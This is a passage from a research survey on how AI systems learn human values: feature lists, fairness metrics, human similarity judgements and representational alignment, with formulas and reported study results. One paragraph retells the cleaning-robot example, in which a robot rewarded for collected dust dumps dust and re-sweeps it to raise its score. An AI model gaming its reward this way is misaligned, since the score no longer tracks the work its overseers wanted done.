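This guarantee fails if the list omits something the person cares about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, regard such gaps as inevitable because no designer can foresee every feature that might matter to a user. In their example, a robot carrying a mug of coffee may need to consider efficiency, the angle of the mug and the distance from the user's possessions.

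Suppose the designer lists length as the only feature of a route, and the user's laptop is on the table. Two routes of equal length, one over the laptop and one beside it, then have identical descriptions. The distance between them is zero under any weights, so the robot cannot learn to prefer one to the other, however much data it gets.

Leaving out a feature also distorts the weight on the remaining one. The user carries the mug 1.5 metres round the laptop instead of 1 metre over it. A negative weight on length makes this choice look like a mistake, while a positive weight makes it look like a preference for long routes. A learner trained mostly on tables with laptops will learn a positive weight, and its robot will then take detours across empty tables.

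Bobu and colleagues also discuss a well-known example in which a robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dust on the floor and sweeping it up again. The representation records how much dust the robot has collected but not whether it has added any to the floor, so cleaning ten rooms can look the same as cleaning one room ten times.

The obvious remedy is a longer list, but extra features bring back the problem of spurious ones. Bobu and colleagues build this trade-off into a measure of how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ matches a person's representation $\phi_H$:

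$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{T}\phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s) \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term takes the best linear translation $F$ from the robot's features into the person's and adds up the remaining errors over all situations $s$. Leaving out "over the laptop" lowers the score because no translation can recover that feature from route length. The second term is a penalty of $\lambda$ for every coordinate the robot uses, including any that a designer adds to stay neutral. To calculate the score, the designer would also need $\phi_H$, which the list is supposed to approximate.

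### Named values with learned weights

Some recent work lists values instead of physical features. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed set of labels such as "efficiency" and "sustainability". Their method first learns what each label means in a given setting, using experts' comparisons of how well different courses of action serve that value. It then applies these meanings to everyone and infers from each person's choices how much weight that person gives to each value.

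They illustrate the model with a driver choosing between two routes. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total if the sustainability scale is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value that matters more. But as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn, the total depends on the units of measurement. The last column halves the numbers for sustainability, as a designer might by counting fuel in larger units, and with the same weights the driver now takes the city route. We therefore can't infer much from a weight of 2 about how much someone cares about efficiency unless we know the scale.

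They tested the method on simulated agents with known weights. In a firefighting scenario with two values, professionalism and proximity, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. It did less well on a simulated road network based on Shanghai's, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For one agent, the true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It wrongly gave sustainability some weight because fast roads also save fuel, and many combinations of weights explain the same choices. The inferred weights still predicted 95% of the agent's preferences between random pairs of routes.

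That 95% comes from the same road network, where speed and fuel economy go together. It is weak evidence about a city that introduces a slow lane for electric cars, just as the labels in the diary example were not enough to divide the weight between agreement and understanding. The experiments also made learning easier by giving the learner each simulated agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it remains unclear how far their results apply to real data.

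Their assumption that everybody shares the meanings of the labels is also doubtful for many values. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes an app that neighbours use to ask each other for help. Its first users, a community of single mothers, understood fairness as a balance between giving and receiving help, so that nobody kept asking without offering any. The developers later discussed the app with a community that supports older people, who often ask for help and seldom volunteer. For this community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. An older person who asks for help ten times and never offers any is acting unfairly by the first definition but not by the second.

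Osman and d'Inverno therefore represent a value as a branching diagram. "Fairness" is at the top, more specific interpretations are below it, and at the bottom are properties that a computer can check, such as whether a user's requests exceed their offers. Each community decides how important each branch is, and the importance of a general concept is an average of those below it. People can add a branch for a new community, but they first have to notice that the old definition does not suit it. An app that carried the old definition of "fairness" over to the second community would have penalised the people it was meant to help.

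### Fixing the distance between people

Research on algorithmic fairness has a different use for a specified metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a system deciding about people, for example on loans or college places, should treat similar people similarly. The principle, known as individual fairness, requires that for every two people $x$ and $y$

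$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $M(x)$ gives the probability of each outcome for person $x$, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $d$ is the distance between the two people for the task. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between their chances of a yes. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants with similar grades and test scores, one from a less wealthy family. If wealth should make no difference, their distance might be 0.01. A system that gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7 then breaks the condition, because the gap of 0.2 is twenty times the allowed 0.01.

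A reward model already satisfies an inequality of this form for the distances between its encodings. But training produces those distances, whereas Dwork and colleagues specify distances first and then require the system to satisfy the inequality.

The metric restricts the decisions but does not fully determine them. Two lenders could use the same metric of creditworthiness while one seeks customers with good credit and the other seeks customers with poor credit. The business chooses the rule that suits it best among those that satisfy the condition, and a computer can find that rule efficiently by linear programming. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so Fleisher objects that a college could reject every applicant and still count as fair. This objection is less serious for a value learner, because a learner that disapproved of everything would contradict its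 positive labels.

Dwork and colleagues assumed the metric instead of deriving it, partly because they did not want to have to trust the business making the decisions. They expected an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to impose or propose a metric that the public could discuss and refine. Ideally the metric would express the truth about who is similar to whom, but otherwise it would express society's best approximation. They acknowledged that justifying access to such a metric was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues remark in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the definition of individual fairness in a way "outsources" the question of what is fair to the search for a suitable similarity function.

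Even with a good metric, the condition has trouble with sharp boundaries. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a principle of this kind rules out a minimum driving age. Someone is almost the same the day before the birthday that qualifies them to drive as on the birthday itself, so their chances of getting a licence would have to be almost the same on both days. Ben-David and colleagues add that if people vary continuously and every decision is a definite yes or no, the only rules that satisfy the condition treat everyone identically. A designer could make $d$ jump at the birthday, but would then be building the decision about who can drive into the metric.

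### Asking judges for the metric

If no regulator can supply the distances, human judges might be able to. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) proposes asking an arbiter, meaning a fair-minded person who knows the task. People find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so most of the questions ask only which of two people is more similar to a third.

1. Choose one person $r$ as a representative.
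2. Sort everybody else by their distance from $r$, using only comparisons.
3. Ask the arbiter for the numerical distance from $r$ to the first and last people on the sorted list. If the two differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people $x$ and $y$ as $|d(r,x) - d(r,y)|$.

Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, while asking about every pair would take 499,500 numerical judgements. By the triangle inequality, the estimate in the last step exceeds the true distance by at most the small rounding error $\alpha$. An underestimate cannot violate the fairness condition, because it only makes the system treat people more alike than necessary.

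An underestimate can still be badly wrong. If two people are equally far from $r$, their estimated distance is zero, although the real distance could be up to twice their distance from $r$. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several representatives and taking the largest estimate for each pair.

Underestimating the distance between cases can be unsafe for a value learner. If an arbiter placed the approved blood draw and the refused one equally far from a third case, the estimated distance between them would be zero, and the learner would extend its approval to the refused one.

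The guarantee also fails if the arbiter's judgements violate the triangle inequality, as Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia suggests they might. Suppose an arbiter puts Jamaica at 0.2 from Cuba, Cuba at 0.2 from Russia and Jamaica at 0.9 from Russia. If Jamaica is the representative, the estimated distance between Cuba and Russia is 0.7, more than three times the arbiter's 0.2.

Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases and never changes opinion, and that if there are several arbiters, they all agree. A relaxed version allows limited errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. To cover people the arbiter has not seen, Ilvento assumes that an algorithm can learn from a person's features whether they fall within a given distance of a representative. The algorithm's own inductive bias then determines the distances for these people.

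Other researchers ask people for less information. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) uses only experts' judgements of which people are equally deserving, on the view that experts probably can't state how similar two people are. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019) fits a metric to people's judgements, assuming that they follow one implicitly.

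*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) replaces the metric with human judgments about pairs of people. Someone who looks at a pair can require that the two get equal treatment, require that one does at least as well as the other, or require nothing. An algorithm then finds the most accurate classifier that meets these requirements to within a chosen tolerance.

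They tried this with 43 undergraduates and records of criminal defendants in Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with each defendant's race, age and criminal history but not whether they had reoffended, and chose which pairs should get the same prediction. Without these requirements, the classifier was wrong about reoffending 32% of the time. Some students' requirements allowed a large gain in fairness for a slight loss of accuracy, but other students' requirements could be met only by mixing in random guesses, which are wrong half the time. At a moderate tolerance, error rates differed by almost 8 percentage points even among students who had each constrained about 16 pairs. Some of this variation may come from the random choice of pairs rather than the students' views.

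Jung and colleagues also combined all 1,432 requirements, and found that the classifier could keep its original accuracy by disregarding roughly a quarter of them. The algorithm drops the requirements that reduce accuracy the most, which aren't necessarily the ones with the weakest moral case. As Jung and colleagues point out, the students were not people affected by such predictions, so the study tests the method but doesn't establish what would be fair to defendants.

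### Objections to a fairness metric

Consulting more arbiters removes random errors but not shared ones. If all the arbiters rate one group's qualifications slightly too low, a thousand of them will produce the same error as ten. Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on unconscious biases, and recommends checking any learned metric against statistics about how whole groups fare. The designer of a value learner could similarly look for kinds of people or cases that it consistently rates lower than expected.

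Fleisher's deeper objection is that someone has to make a moral judgement before there can be a metric. He compares two universities that use algorithms to select students who will succeed. The first university's algorithm favours white applicants, and it is accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second's adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar. Each algorithm satisfies the condition under some metric. Most people would see a moral difference between the two, but the notion of similarity can't explain it.

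This is the circularity that Westen found in the principle of treating like cases alike, and it defeats the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. Individual fairness still has a more modest use, which is to make moral judgements public. If a published metric puts 1400 and 1250 close together, an applicant or a court can challenge that judgement, which nobody can do with the encodings inside a reward model.

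Fleisher also argues that some moral values have no common measure. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in medicine and one in music, and a small rise in the doctor's pay does not settle it. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the rise should have made medicine the better choice. A single distance that combines such values has to weight them against each other. On this view no weighting is correct, so a designer who picks one is making a choice that the values do not determine.

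### Teaching a network a chosen bias

Designers can also specify a bias without stating any distances. They invent many small learning problems with the structure they want and train a network to solve such problems quickly. McCoy and Griffiths first used this method to model how people learn language. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied it to logical concepts, aiming to give a network the human preference for short rules.

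They began with a Bayesian model of how people learn concepts, which contains a grammar for generating rules such as "feature 3 is present and feature 2 is absent". Short rules come up more often than long ones. The objects had four yes-or-no features, so there were 16 possible objects. Marinescu and colleagues drew 10,000 concepts from the grammar and turned each into a small task, with up to 20 labelled examples to learn from and all 16 objects as a test. They then searched for starting parameters $\theta$ that minimise

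$$\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

The expression inside the brackets is the network after one step of training on the examples for task $i$, and $L_i^{\text{test}}$ is its error on the test for that task. The search is for starting parameters from which a little training on any one task leads to the right rule. No single set of parameters could solve all the tasks without further training, because the tasks contradict each other. When four learners trained on the diary labels, a different starting weight on understanding was enough to change the verdict on the new case. Here the designers choose the starting point on purpose, although they don't set any of the weights by hand.

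Marinescu and colleagues compared the network with people in several classic experiments. In one, people learned the categories of 9 of 16 objects and then classified all 16. The network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, nearly as much as the Bayesian model's 98%. An ordinary network's answers accounted for none of it, because the network had learned so little from the same brief training that it gave every object the same score. The comparison therefore shows that the specially trained network learns fast, but not how an ordinary one would generalise once it had fitted the examples.

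A second experiment was less encouraging. People learned the categories of 8 objects. One rule that fits all 8 is that an object belongs to category A if its third and fourth features match (both present or both absent). The table gives the average probability of choosing category A at the end of training.

| Objects | People | Bayesian model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, features match | 96% | 100% | 97% |
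| Learned, features differ | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| New, features match | 65% | 56% | 29% |
| New, features differ | 32% | 44% | 65% |

The network agreed with people about all eight objects it had learned but favoured the opposite answer on all eight new ones. The Bayesian model favoured the same answer as people on all sixteen, so the network had not acquired that model's bias in this case. A developer who checked only the learned objects would have seen nothing wrong. Marinescu and colleagues report that the network accounted for 56% of the variation in people's answers overall, but this figure doesn't show how the errors were distributed.

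Rules about whether two things match are common in ethics. Consent, for instance, depends on whether what was done matches what the person agreed to. To use the method for values, a developer could write a grammar of moral rules and generate thousands of imaginary moral codes in which agreement counts only if the person understood the request. A network trained on those codes should start with a bias towards such rules and need few real judgements to learn the right one. The work on language and on logical concepts included nothing like this. Real cases would also come as text or images instead of four tidy features, and a grammar with no term for whether a person understood a request could not generate a rule about it.

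### Deriving values from other values

De Font-Reaulx would have the designer specify how a person's values depend on one another. His account of instrumental values, which explained why Miriam wants a flu vaccine, is one case of a general formula for the value of an outcome $o$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

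The term $r(o)$ is the value of the outcome for its own sake. Each impact is the person's own estimate of the difference the outcome makes to something else they value. Suppose Miriam believes that vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 0.3 to 0.1. Having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. Her expected value is then $0.1 \times (-10) = -1$ with the vaccine and $0.3 \times (-10) = -3$ without it, so the impact is +2. If she has no feelings about vaccination itself, being vaccinated is worth +2. If she dislikes needles and $r$ is −0.5, it is worth +1.5. If she also knows she is already immune, the impact is zero and being vaccinated is worth −0.5.

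An AI can also make the inference backwards. If it sees Miriam get a flu injection, it can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to stop at the first step and treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. A utility function can represent that Miriam values both vaccination and good health, but not that she wants vaccination for the sake of good health. He supports the proposal with arguments and neuroscience findings about how people compute expected value, but does not test it in an experiment on a value learner.

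The formula leaves several choices to the designer, including which outcomes $x_i$ to list. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, of which −6 is for the flu itself and −4 is for the work it always makes her miss. If the list contains both flu and missed work, the vaccine gets +2 for preventing flu and another +0.8 for preventing missed work, even though the +2 already includes the missed work. To avoid counting the missed work twice, the designer has to list only outcomes that do not cause one another, or use a more careful calculation.

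The designer also has to choose whose probabilities to use. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who values smoking because they falsely believe it is almost harmless. The formula describes what the smoker wants now if it uses their own beliefs, and what they might want if they knew the risks if it uses accurate ones. He leaves open which an AI should serve, and observing the smoker could not settle the question.

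Behaviour also doesn't show how to divide a value between the two parts of the formula. A nurse who gets vaccinated out of duty and Miriam, who only wants to avoid flu, might both value the vaccine at +2. For the nurse, all of that value is in $r$, and a pill that prevented flu equally well would be worth nothing to her unless it also fulfilled the duty. An AI has to work out why each of them wants the vaccine before it can extend the value to the pill.

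Whether the proposal replaces similarity depends on how much of what people value is in $r$. For instrumental values, knowledge of causes and effects can replace similarity. The AI doesn't need to compare the scorpion in the bedroom to a wasp if it knows that stings hurt and that the sleeper dislikes pain. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's observation that a man exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. If every chain of reasons ended in one of a handful of things like pain, a designer could ask people about each of them and derive their other values.

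Many moral views do not fit this picture. Suppose a nurse draws blood from a sedated patient who had refused, and nobody ever finds out. The medical effects are the same as if the patient had agreed. Someone who still objects is objecting to the act itself, so $r$ must capture the difference between the two cases, because no impact term can. An AI that has learned this person's view of blood draws must decide whether that view also covers reading a diary or scanning a brain without permission. For such views, $r$ has to cover about as many new cases as $V$ did, and the learner needs a similarity metric to extend it.

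## Similarity learned from human similarity judgements

People who cannot list the features that matter to them can often still tell which cases seem alike. Someone who objects to a secret blood draw may struggle to say what is wrong with it, yet readily group it with reading a stranger's diary. Some researchers therefore propose asking people what is alike before asking them what is good. Ilvento asked an arbiter similarity questions to get distances between people. A value learner can use people's similarity judgements to shape its representation, then fit values to it. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 established this approach. Later work has changed the questions and sometimes uses a language model instead of a person to answer them.

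### Asking which two are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, developed the idea for robots. Their robot shows a person three movements and asks which two are most alike. A network $\phi$ turns each movement into a short row of numbers, and the distance $d$ between two movements is the squared distance between their encodings. If the person picks $a$ and $b$ and leaves out $c$, training reduces the triplet loss

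$$\max\big(d(a,b) - d(a,c) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(b,a) - d(b,c) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

The loss reaches zero when $a$ and $b$ are closer to each other than either is to $c$, by at least a margin $\alpha$.

Suppose the encoding has two coordinates, a mug's height above the table and its distance from a laptop, both in units of 10 cm. Movement $a$ is low and near the laptop (1, 1), $b$ is low and far from it (1, 5), and $c$ is high and near it (5, 1). The squared distance is 16 from $a$ to $b$, 16 from $a$ to $c$ and 32 from $b$ to $c$. If the person picks $a$ and $b$ as the most similar pair and $\alpha$ is 1, the first term of the loss is 1 and the second is 0. Shrinking the laptop coordinate by 10% removes the loss, because it cuts the squared distance from $a$ to $b$ to about 13. The robot has learned from the person's answer to give height more weight than distance from the laptop.

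The robot then learns what a particular person wants by asking for their preferences between pairs of movements and fitting a reward to the encodings with the Bradley–Terry formula. Bobu and colleagues separate the two stages because preferences depend on the situation. Someone may not mind an empty mug passing over their laptop, so a robot that learned its features from that person's preferences might learn to ignore laptops, even though the same person would mind if the mug were full. Questions about similarity aren't tied to either situation, so one set of answers could serve many tasks and users.

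### Simulated people and real ones

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who cared about four features, such as the distance to a laptop and the angle of the robot's hand. They did not program these features into the robot. In the harder of two simulated worlds, the robot received 2,037 numbers describing each arm movement. They compared the method with networks that had learned from the same number of preference questions, a network that had learned to reconstruct its own input, and a network with random weights.

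The robot asked between 100 and 1,000 similarity questions. For the arm, an embedding learned from 100 questions was no more useful than a random one unless the network had first learned to reconstruct its input. With 1,000 questions, SIRL predicted the preferences of new simulated people better than every alternative in both worlds. But these people were ideal subjects, who never made a mistake and answered by calculating distances over exactly the four features that their rewards depended on.

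Learning a new person's preferences from scratch often worked better than starting from an embedding pretrained on other people's preferences. The network that learned from scratch began with a random embedding and could adjust all its weights, while SIRL's embedding stayed fixed. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that merely correlate with approval, and that the resulting bias is worse than having no pretraining.

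Ten people, most of them with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each about the robot arm. Bobu and colleagues trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. They also gave each person a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen and an empty mug, and collected 100 preferences for it. The embedding was about twice as good as a random one at recovering the two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, but by much less than in the simulations. The gain was almost the same for a person whose own similarity answers were left out of training.

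The interface explains some of the shortfall, because movements could look alike from one angle and different from another. But some participants also struggled to trade off the two features. In the example with three movements, $a$ matches $b$ in height and $c$ in distance from the laptop, so picking a pair requires deciding which feature matters more. This is the kind of value judgement that the circularity argument predicts. Bobu and colleagues accept that similarity questions may not be entirely free of preferences. They also told participants in advance which two features were relevant, so the study doesn't show whether similarity questions can uncover features that nobody has named.

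In their 2024 review of robot representations, Bobu and colleagues conclude that a better-structured representation always takes more human effort. They also want representations that people can interpret. People can answer similarity questions without naming features, but the resulting coordinates are unnamed, as they are in a reward model.

### How errors in similarity become errors in value

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) applied the idea to moral judgements. They first calculated how much harm it does if a learner's similarities differ from a person's.

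Suppose two judged cases have labels $y_0$ and $y_1$ and a similarity of $p$ to each other. A new case has a similarity of $g$ to both, and every case has a similarity (or variance) of 1 to itself. A Gaussian process predicts

$$\hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix} g & g \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & p \\ p & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} y_0 \\ y_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse of the middle matrix has $1/(1-p^2)$ on the diagonal and $-p/(1-p^2)$ off it. Each label therefore gets a weight of $g(1-p)/(1-p^2)$, which simplifies to $g/(1+p)$, so that

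$$\hat{y} = \frac{g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{1+p}$$

A higher $p$ lowers the prediction because two similar cases partly repeat the same evidence. The table compares a learner whose similarities match the person's with two learners that each have one similarity wrong by 0.2. Both labels are 1.

| Learner | Similarity of the judged cases ($p$) | Similarity to the new case ($g$) | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
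| Shares the person's similarities | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Misjudges the new case | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Misjudges the judged cases | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The same mistake changes the prediction nearly three times as much when it concerns the new case. An error of $\epsilon$ in $g$ changes the prediction by $2\epsilon/(1+p)$, which is proportional to the error. An error of $\epsilon$ in $p$ changes it by $2\epsilon g/\big((1+p)(1+p')\big)$, where $p'$ is the learner's mistaken value. Wynn and colleagues extend both results to any number of examples, assuming that all the judged cases are equally similar to one another and to the new ones.

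The assumption that the new case is equally similar to every judged case hides the most serious errors. If the labels are −1 for the diary and +1 for the blog, the formula gives 0 whatever the similarities are. Allowing the new case a similarity of $g_D$ to the diary and $g_B$ to the blog changes the prediction to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{g_B - g_D}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $g_B = 0.5$ and $g_D = 0.4$, the learner predicts +0.13 and summarises the messages. If it overestimates the similarity to the diary by 0.2, it predicts −0.13 and refuses. An error in $p$ can strengthen or weaken the prediction but cannot change its sign as long as $p$ stays below 1.

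### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues then simulated a learner that chooses among actions and receives a score for each choice. Each action had a moral score between −3 and 3, and the "correct" similarity matrix treated two actions as alike if their moral scores were close. The researchers corrupted this matrix to varying degrees in more than 2,300 runs. Learners with more accurate matrices scored higher and took fewer immoral actions, while those with very inaccurate ones did worse than a standard method that uses no similarities. These results confirm the calculation but reveal little about ordinary judgements of similarity, because a learner with the correct matrix already knew which actions were equally good and only had to find out which end of the scale was the moral one.

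For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and paying for a cup of coffee. They asked 200 people to rate the similarity of pairs of actions, and another 200 to rate individual actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness, compassion and difficulty. They averaged at least 20 answers for every pair and every rating.

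Twenty language models supplied the learner's kernels. Sixteen were embedding models, and four were GPT models that rated how related two actions were. The learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and saw the resulting scores. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. GPT-4's similarities were closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.40, and the lowest correlation was 0.06.

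Learners with more human-like kernels generally did better on the held-out actions. The table shows how strongly their average score correlated with their kernels' agreement with people, measured over three sets of pairs.

| Value | All pairs | Pairs within the 25 training actions | Pairs of one training and one held-out action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
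| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

The correlations in the last column are the highest, as the calculation predicts. The same was true of the six values not shown here.

Difficulty was the exception, as Wynn and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from human-like similarity on the held-out actions, and the correlation was negative. They suggest that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities to follow a shared representation. Another possibility is that people rated actions as similar partly because they approved or disapproved of both. For example, stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver have little in common except dishonesty. Similarities like that would help a learner predict morality or fairness but not difficulty, even though different people rated similarity and morality.

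The twenty models also differ in general quality, so the better ones might have succeeded for reasons other than their agreement with people. To test this, Wynn and colleagues blended each model's similarities with the human ones in varying proportions. Every model performed better as the human share rose. This is good evidence that the human similarities themselves helped, but it doesn't show whether they helped because they already contained moral verdicts.

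Wynn and colleagues ran a control experiment intended to show that human similarity does not help with every task. They replaced the moral scores with the number of characters in each description, and built a second kernel from length alone. During learning, the length kernel earned an average of 80.4 points, against 70.2 for the human kernel. On the held-out actions it earned only 44.3, against 48.3, so it generalised worse even though it was built for this task. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky divisions of the actions. The difference was much clearer for morality, where the human kernel led to about 18 immoral choices out of 1,000 on the held-out actions and the length kernel led to 438.

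Nine chat models read the earlier actions and scores as text. Most of them averaged less than one immoral choice, and how closely their similarity judgements matched people's was only weakly related to their performance (a correlation of 0.1). Newer models are even more capable, so the fifty actions are now useful mainly as a test of the theory.

Unlike the learner in the kernel experiments, which had to use the similarities it was given, a language model in ordinary training generalises by similarities of its own. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied which measure of similarity predicts how a model generalises. They trained four models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how training on each value changed the models' adherence to 66 values when two values conflicted. The similarity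 of the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05.

The best predictors, with a correlation of 0.45, compared the network's internal activity on answers that supported a value with its activity on answers that opposed it. No symmetrical measure could have exceeded a correlation of about 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. Liu and colleagues did not ask people for similarity judgements, but even an ordinary text-embedding method predicted substantially better when given examples of behaviour instead of descriptions. A developer who wants people's judgements to guide a model's generalisation should therefore probably ask them to compare examples of behaviour instead of definitions of values.

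### Measuring agreement about similarity

Representational alignment is the degree to which two agents agree on how similar the same items are. Researchers usually measure it by collecting a similarity score from each agent for every pair of items and correlating the two lists. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. A third measure is how often the agents give the same answer to questions of the form "is $x$ closer to $y$ or to $z$?" *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also lists Procrustes analysis, which fits one agent's space onto the other's before comparing them.

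Vision researchers often use an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the most different. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) draws on 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects. The third picture is a minimal context for comparing the other two, and varying it over many questions shows what those two share across contexts.

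A learner's similarity judgements can correlate highly with people's and still contain a disastrous error. Suppose a learner ranks all 1,225 pairs of 50 cases in the same order as people do, except that it puts the least similar pair at the top. The Spearman correlation is still 0.995. If that pair is the approved blood draw and the refused one, the learner will extend approval to the refused draw, and the error will barely affect any overall score. The calculation by Wynn and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, measuring agreement on pairs that link judged cases with the new cases of interest.

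### When unlike representations also learn well

Agreement with people is not always necessary for good generalisation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that the relationship is U-shaped, with both high and low agreement better than medium agreement. They imagine that Alice sees a new object and Bob has to work out where it belongs among objects that they both know. Alice can only tell him which of two familiar objects is closer to it, and Bob interprets her answers in his own representation. If the two would disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of these questions, each answer gives Bob at most

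$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information. At 10% disagreement, $C$ is 0.53, so Bob needs at least 1.9 times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. At 40% he needs at least 34 times as many, and at 50% Alice's answers are worthless to him. Above that they become useful again. If Bob knows that they disagree 90% of the time, he can reverse every answer and do as well as at 10%.

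Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The table shows how often three groups of five models classified unusual pictures correctly.

| Pictures | Most human-like models | Models of average likeness | Least human-like models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
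| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Groups of five are small, and models with the same design tended to resemble one another. The BEiT models all had very low agreement with people but learned well from few examples, which may reflect something else about their design. Across all 491 models, the U-shape accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well they learned from one example per category. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the pictures people had judged. Agreement about household objects may therefore be a poor guide to agreement about moral cases.

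The story of Alice and Bob may not explain why the least human-like models did well, because they weren't trained to reverse people's answers. A simpler explanation is that the tests fitted a new classifier to each model's encodings, which can succeed if some direction in the encoding separates the categories, even if the overall distances between items are nothing like those people perceive. A value learner might succeed in the same way with enough labels. However, the picture tests used categories that people had already defined, so anyone could count the mistakes. Where nobody has judged the new cases, a developer can't tell whether a difference in representation is harmful.

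### Vision models trained on human judgements

If medium agreement is worst, partly succeeding at making a model more human-like could do harm. Early attempts with vision models had mixed results. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a linear transformation fitted to people's odd-one-out choices also improved agreement on objects left out of the fitting. But Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that a naive approach of this kind rearranged close neighbours so much that models got worse at other tasks. Changing the overall arrangement while preserving local relations improved performance.

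Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, extended the approach to much more data than people could label:

1. They adjusted one vision model, the teacher, to match people's odd-one-out choices about everyday objects, including how uncertain people were.
2. The teacher sorted a large collection of photographs into broad groups and answered odd-one-out questions about them, giving a probability for each answer.
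3. Other vision models trained on the teacher's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on test questions. Guessing would match 33%, and people disagree with each other enough to limit any model to about 67%. To check the other models, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. On questions about broadly different categories, the models' agreement with the majority rose from 36–57% to 66–69% after training. One model had originally placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after training it placed them near other animals.

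The changes also helped with tasks unrelated to similarity. Models improved on 32 of 40 tests in which they had to learn categories from a single example each. Accuracy on photographs that fool most models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also became uncertain about the questions that people took longest to answer, whereas most had not been uncertain about them before.

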